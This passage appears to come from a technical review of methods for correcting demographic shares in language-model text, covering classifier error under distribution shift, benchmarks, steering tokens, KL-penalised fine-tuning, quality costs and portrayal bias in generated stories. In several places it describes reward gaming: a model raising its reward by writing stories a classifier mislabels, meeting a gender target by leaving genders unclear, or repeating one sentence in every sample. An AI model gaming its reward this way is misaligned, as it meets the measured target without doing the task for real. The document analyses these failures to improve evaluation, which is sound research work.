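A cruder reward that depended only on whether an outcome appeared too often or too rarely would err in the other direction. In batches of 64, it would push any outcome with a target below about 1.6% up to roughly 1.1%, almost six times the Pacific Islander share.

The study's opinion tasks came closest to demographic groups, but they measured how members of a group answer, not how often the group appears. In one, the model read how people in a given country had answered a survey question and then had to answer as one of them. Training on these questions and on drawing coloured balls from an urn removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of different demographic groups.

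The reward could be used to control how often each group appears in stories, because it needs only a finite set of outcomes and a rule that assigns each text to one of them. A classifier that labels the main character's gender could serve as that rule. Arabi and colleagues did not try this, and it would carry a risk that their numerical tasks avoid. If the classifier mislabeled some stories about men as stories about women, the model could raise its reward by writing more of the mislabeled stories.

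## Does a correction hold on new prompts and new kinds of text?

A correction can work on the prompts a developer used to fit it and still fail on others. In the few published tests, corrected demographic shares mostly carried over to new occupations when the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But one method controlled gender fairly well in short answers and had almost no effect on gender in full stories.

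Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, define a distribution shift as any change from one distribution, the source, to another, the target. A correction can involve several such changes:

- The target share differs from the group's share of the training data. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of their model's biographies to be about women, although it had learned from Wikipedia, where women are a minority. The developer makes this change on purpose.
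- The prompts differ from those used to fit the correction. A developer may balance stories about doctors and lawyers, and users may then ask for stories about firefighters, or for film scripts.
- The classifier has to label text unlike its training data. For example, a labeller trained on encyclopedia entries may have to work out the main character's gender in a bedtime story.

Changing a group's share can make the classifier less accurate. In skewed training data, the word "nurse" is good evidence that a text is about a woman, so a classifier may learn to rely on it. Once a correction makes half the nurses men, the word no longer indicates gender, and a classifier that relies on it makes most of its mistakes on the texts that the correction added.

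Labelling mistakes distort the correction. Suppose 7.4% of the biography model's drafts are about women, and software filters the drafts until it labels half of those it keeps as being about women. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, only 72% of the texts with that label are really about women, because women are so rare in the drafts. Women's true share of the kept texts is therefore 36%. If specificity drops to 0.90 on a new kind of text, their true share falls to 22%, even though the software still labels half of the kept texts as being about women.

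### What the benchmarks measure

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift. One of them, CivilComments-WILDS, contains 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers labelled for toxicity and for mentions of demographic groups. A classifier decides whether each comment is toxic. For each of eight identities, such as "male", evaluators split the comments that mention it into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups of comments. They report the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

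This score helps identify classifiers that treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Average accuracy can hide this problem. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on this dataset but the lowest accuracy on the worst group.

Such a classifier can change a group's share if a developer uses it as a filter. If 10% of a chatbot's drafts mention a group, and the filter wrongly discards 20% of those drafts but only 5% of the others, then 8.6% of the drafts users see will mention the group. CivilComments-WILDS can reveal such errors, but it doesn't measure the group's share.

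*The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for text generation. In one of its tasks, ToTTo, a model writes a sentence describing highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Gehrmann and colleagues looked up the people in these tables in Wikidata, a public database, and built test subsets by gender, ethnicity and continent of nationality.

Some groups were too small to compare. Only seven people in the test set had a recorded gender other than male or female, so the gender comparison covers only men and women. Just 19 countries had more than ten people, and Kenya was the only one in Africa. Fewer than 150 people had a recorded ethnicity. Of these, 128 were African American, including only 21 women. Gehrmann and colleagues compared the African Americans with a set of US citizens that had the same numbers of men and women, so that gender mix would not look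 like an effect of ethnicity.

These gender subsets don't test a change in the kind of text, because they are selected from the existing test set. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (Mille, Dhole and colleagues, 2021), which describes how GEM's special test sets were built, distinguishes between selecting part of an existing test set, altering its inputs, and collecting new data of a different kind. For the new data, the team collected news articles about Covid-19 to test summarisation models trained on older news. Mille and colleagues found that ordinary test sets overestimate how well models handle new topics.

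Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, built a test set of 1,527 biographies of women, including scientists and women from Asia and Africa. Their system receives a person's name and occupation, searches the web and writes a biography section by section. On ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the real Wikipedia article, the system scored 21.8 for a general sample of biographies, 19.3 for women, 18.4 for women in Asia and 17.3 for women in Africa.

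Fan and Gardent link the gap to there being less evidence about women on the web. On average, the search results shared 39.8% of their words with the real article in the general sample, but only 24.9% in the women's set. Fine-tuning on other women's biographies raised the scores for women in Asia and Africa by about half a point. The test has no set of men with equally little evidence, so it can't separate the effect of the evidence from any other effect of gender.

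These benchmarks measure quality by group but not each group's share of the text, because the model doesn't choose whom to write about. The comments already exist, the ToTTo table determines whom the sentence is about, and Fan and Gardent's system receives a name. Story writing would leave that choice to the model, but Gehrmann and colleagues excluded it from GEM because researchers lacked good ways to evaluate it. Audits such as the one by van der Linden and colleagues do measure share, but they don't follow a corrected model from one kind of prompt to another. The evidence on whether a correction holds therefore comes from small tests in papers that propose correction methods.

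### Why classifiers fail on generated text

Most corrections depend on a classifier, and a classifier that does well on its own test data can fail on a language model's output. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, offer an explanation. (They are a different team from the one behind AP-Bench.) They study filtering, in which software generates several texts and keeps one that the classifier accepts. For a prompt h, the probability of each filtered text x is proportional to

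p_h(x) × c(x)

where p_h(x) is the probability that the model writes x in response to the prompt, and c(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that x has the wanted property. If c(x) were right for every possible text, the filter would work on every prompt. But training only makes it accurate on average over one collection of texts, and each prompt leads the model to write a different mix.

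The classifier may also have learned to rely on features that only happen to occur with toxicity in its training data. In posts from an internet forum, for example, toxic comments may contain more grammatical errors than polite ones. A classifier trained on those posts could learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. A language model rarely makes such errors, so the classifier would miss its toxic text.

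Invariant learning tries to prevent this by dividing the training data into "environments" where the accidental clues differ in strength, such as comments from different websites. It then looks for a single classifier that is the best possible one in every environment:

minimise Σ R_e(θ), subject to θ minimising R_e(θ) for every environment e

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and R_e is its average loss in environment e. A classifier that relied on grammar would do well in environments where grammatical errors correlate with toxicity and badly where they don't, so it couldn't be the best in both kinds of environment. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, practical methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss when the classifier behaves differently across environments.

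Training data often has no useful labels for environments, so Zheng and colleagues propose a way to create them. They damage each text so that, ideally, only accidental clues remain, for example by scrambling its words or keeping only metadata such as who posted it. They then train a classifier on the damaged versions and group the original texts by its predictions.

They tested these methods on toxicity, not gender. In one experiment, they had GPT-3 add grammatical errors to toxic comments in the training data and to non-toxic comments in the test data, which made the errors a misleading clue. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, which made the clue relatively more useful. An ordinary classifier was right only 6% of the time. The strongest penalty raised this to 16%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

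Zheng and colleagues then trained classifiers on CivilComments and tested them on text written by GPT-3, which human annotators had labeled to provide the correct answers. Some of the prompts given to GPT-3 were sentences from the web. The others followed a template in which someone with a given profession makes a controversial or offensive remark during a heated conversation. The ordinary classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.54 on text from the web prompts and 0.16 on text from the template prompts.

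F1 also depends on how common toxic text is, so part of this gap may not reflect worse classification. However, the average loss was higher on the profession prompts, at 0.99 compared with 0.64. On those prompts, the trained classifier did worse than one that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic, which would have a loss of about 0.69.

When Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty strength using held-out training data, none of the invariant methods did significantly better than ordinary training. When they instead used labelled samples of the generated text, one method did better on the profession prompts, with a loss of 0.69 against 1.02 for the ordinary classifier in the same comparison. Always guessing 50% would also give a loss of about 0.69.

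The best invariant result therefore required labelled text from the new prompts. A developer who has such text can more simply use it to estimate the classifier's error rates on those prompts and correct the measured share directly.

Gender may be easier to classify than toxicity when a text uses pronouns or titles, because "she" means much the same in a forum post and a bedtime story. The risk of misclassification is greater when a classifier has to infer gender from names, occupations or other context.

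### New occupations

Smith and colleagues tested whether a correction transfers to professions not used in training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with nine billion parameters, on children's stories about eight professions, using a loss that penalised both an uneven gender split and divergence from the original model. They measured the gender balance in stories about six other professions, with 2,048 stories per profession from each of five training runs. The stories became significantly more balanced for four of the six professions and less balanced for the other two.

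One possible explanation, which Smith and colleagues did not test, is that the model partly learned a general push towards one gender. Before the correction, women were 18% of the lawyers in its stories. Raising that to 50% multiplies the odds of a woman by 4.6. The same push would raise a profession from 10% women to 34%, which is an improvement, but it would take an evenly split profession to 82%. A general push also can't correct errors that run in both directions, as other models' errors do. Van der Linden and colleagues found that three of their four models made most chemists and doctors women, although women are 36% of real chemists and 46% of real doctors, while electricians were men even more often than in reality.

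Only the profession changed from prompt to prompt in the test. Every prompt asked for a story in very simple words, requested roughly equal chances of male and female characters, and supplied an opening that ended with the profession and the word "named". The results don't show what would happen with a different opening or another kind of text.

Each story scores 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender is unclear, and the training target is an average of zero. A model could reach this target without balancing female and male characters, by making every character's gender unclear. The reported measure of imbalance would not show this, because it leaves out the unclear stories.

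Some sample stories from a corrected version of the model show how the rule could miss a character's gender. A doctor and a lawyer, both called Ben before the correction, are called Sam afterwards, and both stories later refer to Sam as "he". The rule uses only the first two sentences, which have no pronouns in these stories, so it can use only the name. A developer who repeats this test should report how many stories are unclear and label some of them by hand.

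Jiang and colleagues tested whether their steering tokens, which the model draws at learned rates before it answers, also work for new occupations. Their main results already covered new wordings, because they used separate sets of 100 paraphrases for training and testing. To test new occupations, they trained models on 25 UK occupations and tested them on 14 US ones. The table gives the average gap between women's share and its target in percentage points, first for the workforce target and then for the even one.

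| Model | No training | Steering tokens, trained on US occupations | Steering tokens, trained on UK occupations | Instruction tuning on UK occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0, 30.6 | 8.6, 6.1 | 7.8, 5.0 | 15.8, 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.9, 30.0 | 15.8, 5.4 | 9.5, 6.1 | 18.7, 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1, 35.6 | 10.8, 9.1 | 8.4, 13.4 | 10.9, 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.5, 26.9 | 6.8, 7.5 | 8.8, 12.0 | 14.7, 8.5 |

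Steering tokens trained on UK occupations reduced the error in every case. The workforce results are more informative, because a model can meet an even target by applying one rule to every occupation. To meet a workforce target for an occupation absent from training, it has to estimate a suitable share from other information it has about that occupation. An average error of 8 to 10 points suggests that the models can do this roughly, but that is still a large error for the most skewed jobs. Women are about 4% of US construction and extraction workers, so a model that was 8 points too high would triple their share.

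Both Llama models had larger errors on the even target with steering tokens than with instruction tuning, although that target should have been easier to transfer. Oddly, three of the four models also came closer to the US workforce when trained on UK occupations than on US ones. Random variation between training runs might explain this. It is also unclear which occupations the researchers tested, because the paper's text describes a test on US occupations while the caption to the results refers to UK datasets. The general finding that the method transfers is more reliable than the small differences in the table.

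### From short answers to full stories

Jiang and colleagues also asked for short stories about a day in the life of someone with a given occupation. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, labelled the character's gender in each story. In a separate test, the target was an equal mix of positive, negative and neutral stories. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The gender figures are averages over the UK and US occupations and both kinds of target.

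| Model | Gender: no training | Gender: instruction tuning | Gender: DPO | Gender: steering tokens | Sentiment: no training | Sentiment: steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 31 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29 | 28 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 35 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 33 | 19 |

No form of training changed the gender results much. Telling the models to follow real-world statistics made the results worse in every model. Steering tokens, however, cut the sentiment error by between a quarter and a little over half.

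Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the tokens worked better for sentiment in stories too. But the two tests differ in more than the attribute they measure. The sentiment prompt specified a story with "a specific emotional tone", which encourages the model to choose one, while the gender prompt didn't mention gender.

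Another possibility is that the training changed how the models answer questions about gender without changing how they choose characters. The DPO results fit this explanation. In short answers, DPO's error on the even target was 50 points, apparently because the models chose only one gender for each occupation. In stories, the error was between 28 and 36 points, close to that of the untrained models. If the same models produced both sets of results, the change in their short answers hardly affected their stories.

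However, the paper does not make clear whether the researchers trained separate models on stories. If they did, the problem was weak training rather than a failure to transfer. Only a few of the several hundred tokens in a story decide the character's gender, so they make up a much smaller part of what the model learns from than in a short answer, which may have only a few tokens, one of them stating the gender.

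The steering token may also have lost its influence over the text. Let t be the rate at which the model draws the woman's token, a the probability that a story is about a woman after that token, and b the probability after the man's token. Women's share of the stories is then

t × a + (1 − t) × b

In short answers, the drawn token nearly always matched the stated gender, so a was close to 1 and b close to 0. If a were 0.9 and b were 0.7 in stories about nurses, lowering t from 80% to 50% would reduce women's share only from 86% to 80%. If a and b were equal, changing t would have no effect on women's share.

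A developer could check this by generating 100 stories after each token and counting the women in each set. If the two counts are similar, the token has little effect on the stories. If they are far apart, the problem is how often the model generates each token. Jiang and colleagues report how well the token matched the text for gender questions, but not for stories.

Stories that never state a gender may also account for some of the error. If 40% of stories stated no gender and the rest were evenly split, women and men would each make up 30% of the total. Against a target of 50% each, that would count as an error of 20 points, even though neither gender was favoured.

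Smith and colleagues showed that training can change the share of characters of each gender in stories, at least under favourable conditions. Their model learned from its own stories, 512 per training step, each scored for the character's gender. The stories were at most 200 tokens long, and the prompt made the model name the character immediately, so it chose the gender almost at the start, much as it does in a short answer.

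This suggests that where the choice comes in the text may matter more than how long the text is. Researchers could test this by training one model on stories that begin with a name and another on stories where the gender emerges later, with the same length and training method. Until someone does, a developer who controls the format can have each story begin by naming its main character, and should measure the shares again for every format that leaves the choice until later.

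## What does correction cost in quality, and does it make portrayals fairer?

A biography model could reach an even split by repeating two texts, one about a woman and one about a man, so developers have to check the quality of the text as well as each group's share. Most published tests on text found little loss of quality, but several were poorly suited to detecting it. Correcting a group's share also does not by itself make portrayals fairer. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found that models still described women and men differently even when they wrote about women more often.

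### Distance from a skewed model

An invented biography has no correct version to compare it with, so Khalifa and colleagues treat the base model as the standard for fluent text and report the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from it. KL divergence also detects a loss of variety, because a model that puts all its probability on a few sentences is usually far from the base model.

The base model's skew is part of the standard, so a biography model that writes about women half the time must be at least 0.65 nats from the base model, however good its text is. The measure also favors models that keep the base model's slant in how it portrays women and men. Suppose the base model mentions family in 60% of women's biographies and 30% of men's. Two corrected models both write about women half the time, but one keeps the 60% rate for women and the other lowers it to 30%. The first is 0.65 nats from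 the base model and the second is 0.74, so the second scores worse even though it treats women and men alike.

Perplexity has a similar bias. It is the exponential of a model's average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means better prediction. A corrected model does slightly worse on real Wikipedia biographies because it generates women more often than they appear there. If women were 7.4% of the test biographies, the correction alone would add an average of 0.43 nats to each text's negative log probability. For 100-token texts, that would raise a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.09, so a clearly larger rise would suggest other damage. Researchers can also score the generated text with a separate model, but this method favors predictable wording.

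Smith and colleagues corrected an image model that drew too many lions and too few foxes and wolves. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real photographs and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Because a balanced model would look worse against an unbalanced set of photographs, they first reweighted the photographs to give six kinds of animal equal shares. The correction still clearly damaged quality. The distance rose from 15.9 to 21.0, and the researchers could see the damage in the images. About 8% of the corrected model's images showed animals outside the six kinds, and some images blended several animals into one. The mix of animals did become more even, with its total variation distance from an even split falling from 0.306 to 0.101.

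### Repetition across texts

Some measures of variety are calculated from one text at a time. Dist-1, for example, divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. It detects repetition within a text but not a model that writes the same good sentence every time. Self-BLEU detects repetition across texts. BLEU measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references. A high score means that the outputs repeat one another.

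Khalifa and colleagues used these measures to compare their training method with three that maximise a reward. They ran 17 tasks on GPT-2, each requiring every text to have a particular feature, such as the word "Paris", a word from a list about politics, or a very positive tone. Their method trains the model to imitate the distribution closest to GPT-2's in which every text has the feature. The first alternative rewarded only the feature. The second rewarded texts with a high probability under that closest distribution, and the third rewarded the feature but subtracted a KL penalty.

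On the very positive task, the second alternative produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. With the KL penalty, that sentence and one other made up 80% of the output. The first alternative produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance". The sample texts from Khalifa and colleagues' own method each appeared once. The journalism sentence has no repeated words, so its Dist-1 is a perfect 1, and someone who read it once would find nothing wrong.

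Across all 17 tasks, Khalifa and colleagues' method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best overall variety scores, but its correction was less complete. When training stopped after 30,000 steps, some texts still lacked the required feature, and the method with the KL penalty produced that feature slightly more often.

These results come from pointwise constraints, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison on biographies, where the target was a share of the texts. Their method raised women's share of the biographies from 7.4% to about 36%, against a target of 50%. In a separate run with four targets, it did better at reducing common subjects than at increasing rare ones. Science rose from 1.5% to 20% and art from 10% to 32%, both short of their 40% targets, while business and sports, which had to fall to 10%, ended within two points of it.

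### How strongly to hold the model in place

The Gemma experiment on children's stories shows how a developer can trade share against distance from the base model. For each profession, Smith and colleagues minimised

(average gender score)² + λ × KL divergence from the base model

where a story scores 1 for a female character and −1 for a male one. (This λ is a penalty weight, unrelated to the tilt parameter.) The base model made 18% of its lawyers women. If every story states a gender and training finds the exact minimum, the formula gives these results for lawyers:

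| Penalty weight λ | Women's share | KL divergence from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 0.26 |

In theory, a weight of 0.1 gets within two points of the target, and lowering it further changes little. Real training is less exact, but Smith and colleagues found that, as expected, a lower weight gave a more even split and moved the model further from the original. At its best, this method left less than a third of the imbalance that Khalifa and colleagues' method left on the same stories, but it moved the model further from the original. A second method, which used the exponential tilt as a reward, was slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' at the same distance from the original.

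Smith and colleagues measured the total change in the model by adding the KL divergences in both directions. Even with the weakest penalty, the sum was below 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token. They take this as a sign that the model had barely changed.

The average per token is not very reassuring, because a correction should change only the few tokens that set the character's gender. Raising women's share of lawyers from 18% to 50% requires a two-way divergence of 0.49 nats. A total of 1.7 nats could partly reflect real faults, depending on how skewed the other professions were. For example, if 10% of the corrected stories contained an error that the base model made once in 10,000 stories, that would add 0.70 nats per story, or 0.0035 nats per token in a 200-token story.

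Reading the stories would reveal such errors, but the paper prints only four from before the correction and four from after. Smith and colleagues see no loss of quality in them, but if 10% of stories were faulty, a set of four would contain no faulty ones 66% of the time. The characters in the corrected samples also seem less like adults with jobs, a change that neither the share nor the divergence per token would show. The original doctor drives a car to the park and the original teacher has students, while the corrected doctor plays with a toy car all day and the corrected teacher has lots of toys. With so few stories this may be chance, but a developer should check for it.

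### Benchmark scores and human ratings

Developers often test a fine-tuned model on standard benchmarks to see whether it has lost other abilities. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen models to match the gender mix of UK occupations, then tested them on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and IFEval (following instructions).

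| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 26.9 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Instruction tuning | 27.6 | 81.7 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| Steering tokens | 26.9 | 81.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 28.8 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 42.9 |
| Instruction tuning | 27.8 | 61.6 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| DPO | 28.0 | 61.9 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
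| Steering tokens | 27.5 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 42.2 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the training had a negligible effect. The mathematics scores support this, but the MMLU scores can't. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and a model that starts at 27% could hardly score lower even if the training had harmed it. A model that solves 81% of the mathematics problems should probably score higher than 27% on MMLU, so the low score may come from how the researchers ran the test or read the answers.

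IFEval scores fell by 0.7 to 3.7 points in all six comparisons. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but the consistent direction suggests a slight real loss. IFEval may be the most important of the four tests to monitor, because Arabi and colleagues found that another method of training on target probabilities cut a model's instruction-following score by 23 points.

None of the four benchmarks involves writing a biography or a story, so they don't show whether the model's writing became duller or more repetitive. They also don't show whether the correction worked. For example, DPO left the larger model further from the UK workforce figures than it was without training, yet its benchmark scores look similar to the others.

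Human readers can judge the writing itself, but their average rating can change just because the mix of texts has changed. Suppose readers give a biography model's texts about men 4.0 out of 5 and its texts about women 3.6, perhaps because it learned from fewer biographies of women. If 7.4% of the texts are about women, the average is 3.97. Raising that share to 50% lowers the average to 3.80, even if no biography gets worse. A developer should therefore report ratings separately for each group. Readers should also see enough texts together to notice repetition.

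### Who appears and how they appear

Mickel and colleagues developed a method called GAS(P) to compare how a model describes women and men when the prompt doesn't mention gender. They applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, using requests for a persona or a biography of someone in each of 63 occupations. The method works as follows:

1. Generate texts from prompts that leave gender open, and others from prompts that ask for a woman or a man.
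2. Label the open texts by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." and "Mr."
3. For each occupation, find the "marked" words, which appear significantly more often in one gender's texts than in the other's. To keep common words such as "the" off the lists, the test takes into account how often each word occurs in ordinary English and in the generated texts as a whole.
4. Compare the marked words from the open prompts with those from the prompts that specified gender.
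5. Test whether the results for women and men differ across occupations.

The fourth step represents each word as a vector, so that words with similar meanings are close together. For every word c in a list C, software finds the nearest word t in another list T, and averages the distances:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ min d(c, t)

The bias score of a word list C is CH(C, W) − CH(C, M), where W and M are the lists for women and men from prompts that specified gender. Suppose the marked words for women from the open prompts are on average 0.45 from their nearest match in W and 0.60 from their nearest match in M. Their score is then −0.15, so they are closer to the language the model uses when explicitly asked for a woman. A positive score means that a list is closer to the language for men.

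On average across occupations, all three models wrote about women more often than men, and overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics. The two newer models did so more than GPT-3.5. Women's share hardly changed in manual trades such as plumbing and carpentry. GPT-3.5 and Llama never wrote about non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini never did so for 35 of the 63 occupations.

The portrayals still differed. In every occupation that Mickel and colleagues could score, the marked words for women were closer to the explicit language for women than the marked words for men were. Among GPT-4o-mini's engineers, for example, "empowered" and "young" marked the women, and "startup" and "technical" marked the men. The researchers also grouped the marked words by meaning. Thirty groups were at least 50% more common for one gender and appeared in at least three occupations in every model. Most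 of these were more common for women, with themes such as empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy. A group with "sports" and "basketball" was more common for men. One group contained "woman" and "female", but men had no matching group.

Many of these words are compliments, but Mickel and colleagues argue that they can still do harm when they form a pattern. Stories about inspirational women can suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome unfair barriers, and stories in which women do the advocacy can suggest that fixing those barriers is women's job. Someone could reply that women in male-dominated jobs often do take on this work, so a story that mentions it is realistic. As with target shares, the disagreement is over whether the text should match the world or improve on it. The method shows that portrayals differ, but it can't settle which version is right,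 and the study did not measure effects on readers.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. The researchers removed pronouns before calculating the score, but they don't describe doing the same for first names or words such as "female". Their published lists for software engineers include "Alice" among the women's words and "Nathaniel" among the men's. Such words would push the scores apart even if the characters were otherwise described identically. The method also excludes the most one-sided occupations, where one gender makes up less than 10% of the texts, which left fewer than 36 occupations for each model.

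Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, women's share rose and the portrayals became more different from each other, though the evidence for the second change is fairly weak (p = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men). OpenAI has not said how it trained GPT-4o-mini, so outsiders cannot tell whether a deliberate correction caused either change. Mickel and colleagues did not apply a correction, but their warning that raising a group's share may spread harmful portrayals follows from arithmetic. If 30% of a model's biographies of women contain a certain stereotype, raising women's share from 7.4% to 50% increases the number of such biographies from 22 to 150 per 1,000.

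A developer can correct portrayals with the same tools as shares, provided that software can recognise the problem. In the earlier example, the base model mentioned family in 60% of women's biographies and 30% of men's. The developer could aim for 50% of all biographies to be about women and 15% to be about women and mention their family (30% of the women's biographies, the same rate as the men's). A tilt that met both targets would move the model only 0.09 nats further from the base model than correcting the share alone. However, this fixes only the differences someone has thought to list.

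### Stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of recent models, examined whether the listener's gender changes a story. It asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, varying the storyteller (12 roles, such as mother or uncle), the family's country of origin (35 countries) and whether the child was a daughter or a son. It requested five stories for each combination and kept 62,873 after discarding refusals and failures.

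They counted words from published lists. "Agency" words are about acting and achieving, and "communion" words are about warmth and relationships. The last column adjusts for differences between models, countries and storytellers.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
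| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |

Stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. The ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall, and it was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at about 49%.

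A 150-word story for a son has about 5.2 agency words on average, and one for a daughter has about 4.8. A parent could not notice this difference in a single story.

These results are indirect evidence about portrayal. The prompts specified who would hear the story, not who would be in it, so a story for a daughter may be about a boy or a rabbit, and the word counts cover every character. The counts might differ partly because the models chose more girls as heroes in stories for daughters. Knowing the main character's gender in each story would help test this.

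Word counts may also miss what readers notice. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed on which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability or family. The correlation between their judgements and the word counts was fairly strong for communion (0.67), but not clearly different from zero for agency (0.25) or ability (0.04). The three also had limited agreement with an AI judge, GPT Astra-6. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main results as differences in wording rather than in what the characters get to do.

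Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, studied 349,920 children's stories in eight languages, generated from prompts that varied the child's gender. In every language, two models with 8 billion parameters used more communal descriptions when the prompt specified a girl. One of them, Qwen3-8B, placed boys more often in forests and by rivers, and girls more often in kitchens and gardens.

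A third model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no difference in how it portrayed girls and boys. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its poor vocabulary, since it used the same generic phrases for everyone. A correction that made a model's writing blander could improve its bias score in the same way. Developers should therefore check a smaller gap in portrayal against a measure of variety such as Self-BLEU.

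### When the measures disagree

A model can meet every target a developer sets and still be badly skewed at the intersection of two groups. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, each about one doctor, and the targets are 50% women and 50% Black characters, with the rest White. The model could meet both targets by writing about 50 White women and 50 Black men, with no Black women at all.

| | Women | Men | Total |
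|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| White | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both shares are exactly right, but Black men and White women have almost disappeared. Setting a target of 25 for each combination would fix this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders and the eight US census categories for race and ethnicity make 16 combinations in each occupation. If the targets followed the population, Pacific Islander women would appear in about one story in 1,000. Jiang and colleagues controlled gender and race separately and left combinations to later research.

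Matching the workforce in each job can conflict with representing women equally overall. Suppose women are 90% of nurses and 15% of engineers, and users request three stories about engineers for every story about a nurse. A model that matches the workforce in each job will write about women in about 34% of its stories. To reach 50%, it would have to exceed women's share of the workforce in at least one job.

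Measures of portrayal can conflict too, on the same texts. In the bedtime stories, words for high morality were 1.7% more common for sons, which suggests that their stories put slightly more emphasis on good behaviour. Words for low morality were 19% more common, so the ratio of high to low was about 15% lower for sons, which suggests the opposite. Two models can also have similar ratios of agency to communion words for different reasons. For sons, GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words and about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and about as many communion words. A developer who saw only the ratio would not know which kind of language to change.

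### Real people and history

A correction can also make a text false. Google apologised after its Gemini model responded to a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with images of people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. Mickel and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been a correction that changed who appeared regardless of context. The founders' race and gender are on record, so there was no under-representation to correct.

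Truth is the only correct target for a text about a named person or for a complete list, such as all the winners of a prize. But if a user asks for ten notable chemists, a model can name more women without saying anything false, because it is choosing from a much longer list. It may make more mistakes about these women if it has less information about them, as Fan and Gardent's work on Wikipedia biographies suggests, so developers should check factual accuracy separately for each group.

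Historical fiction falls in between. A realistic story about a US Supreme Court justice in 1950 has to feature a man, because the first woman joined the court in 1981. A story about a doctor in 1950 can feature a woman, since women already practised medicine, although a realistic share of women among doctors would be lower than today's. If a user asks for a story that ignores history, a model can write one without misleading anyone.

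Developers can test for this problem by giving the model prompts with documented answers and counting the characters with the wrong gender or race before and after the correction. The test has to be fairly large, because a corrected model that makes no mistakes on 200 such prompts could still have a true error rate as high as 1.5%.
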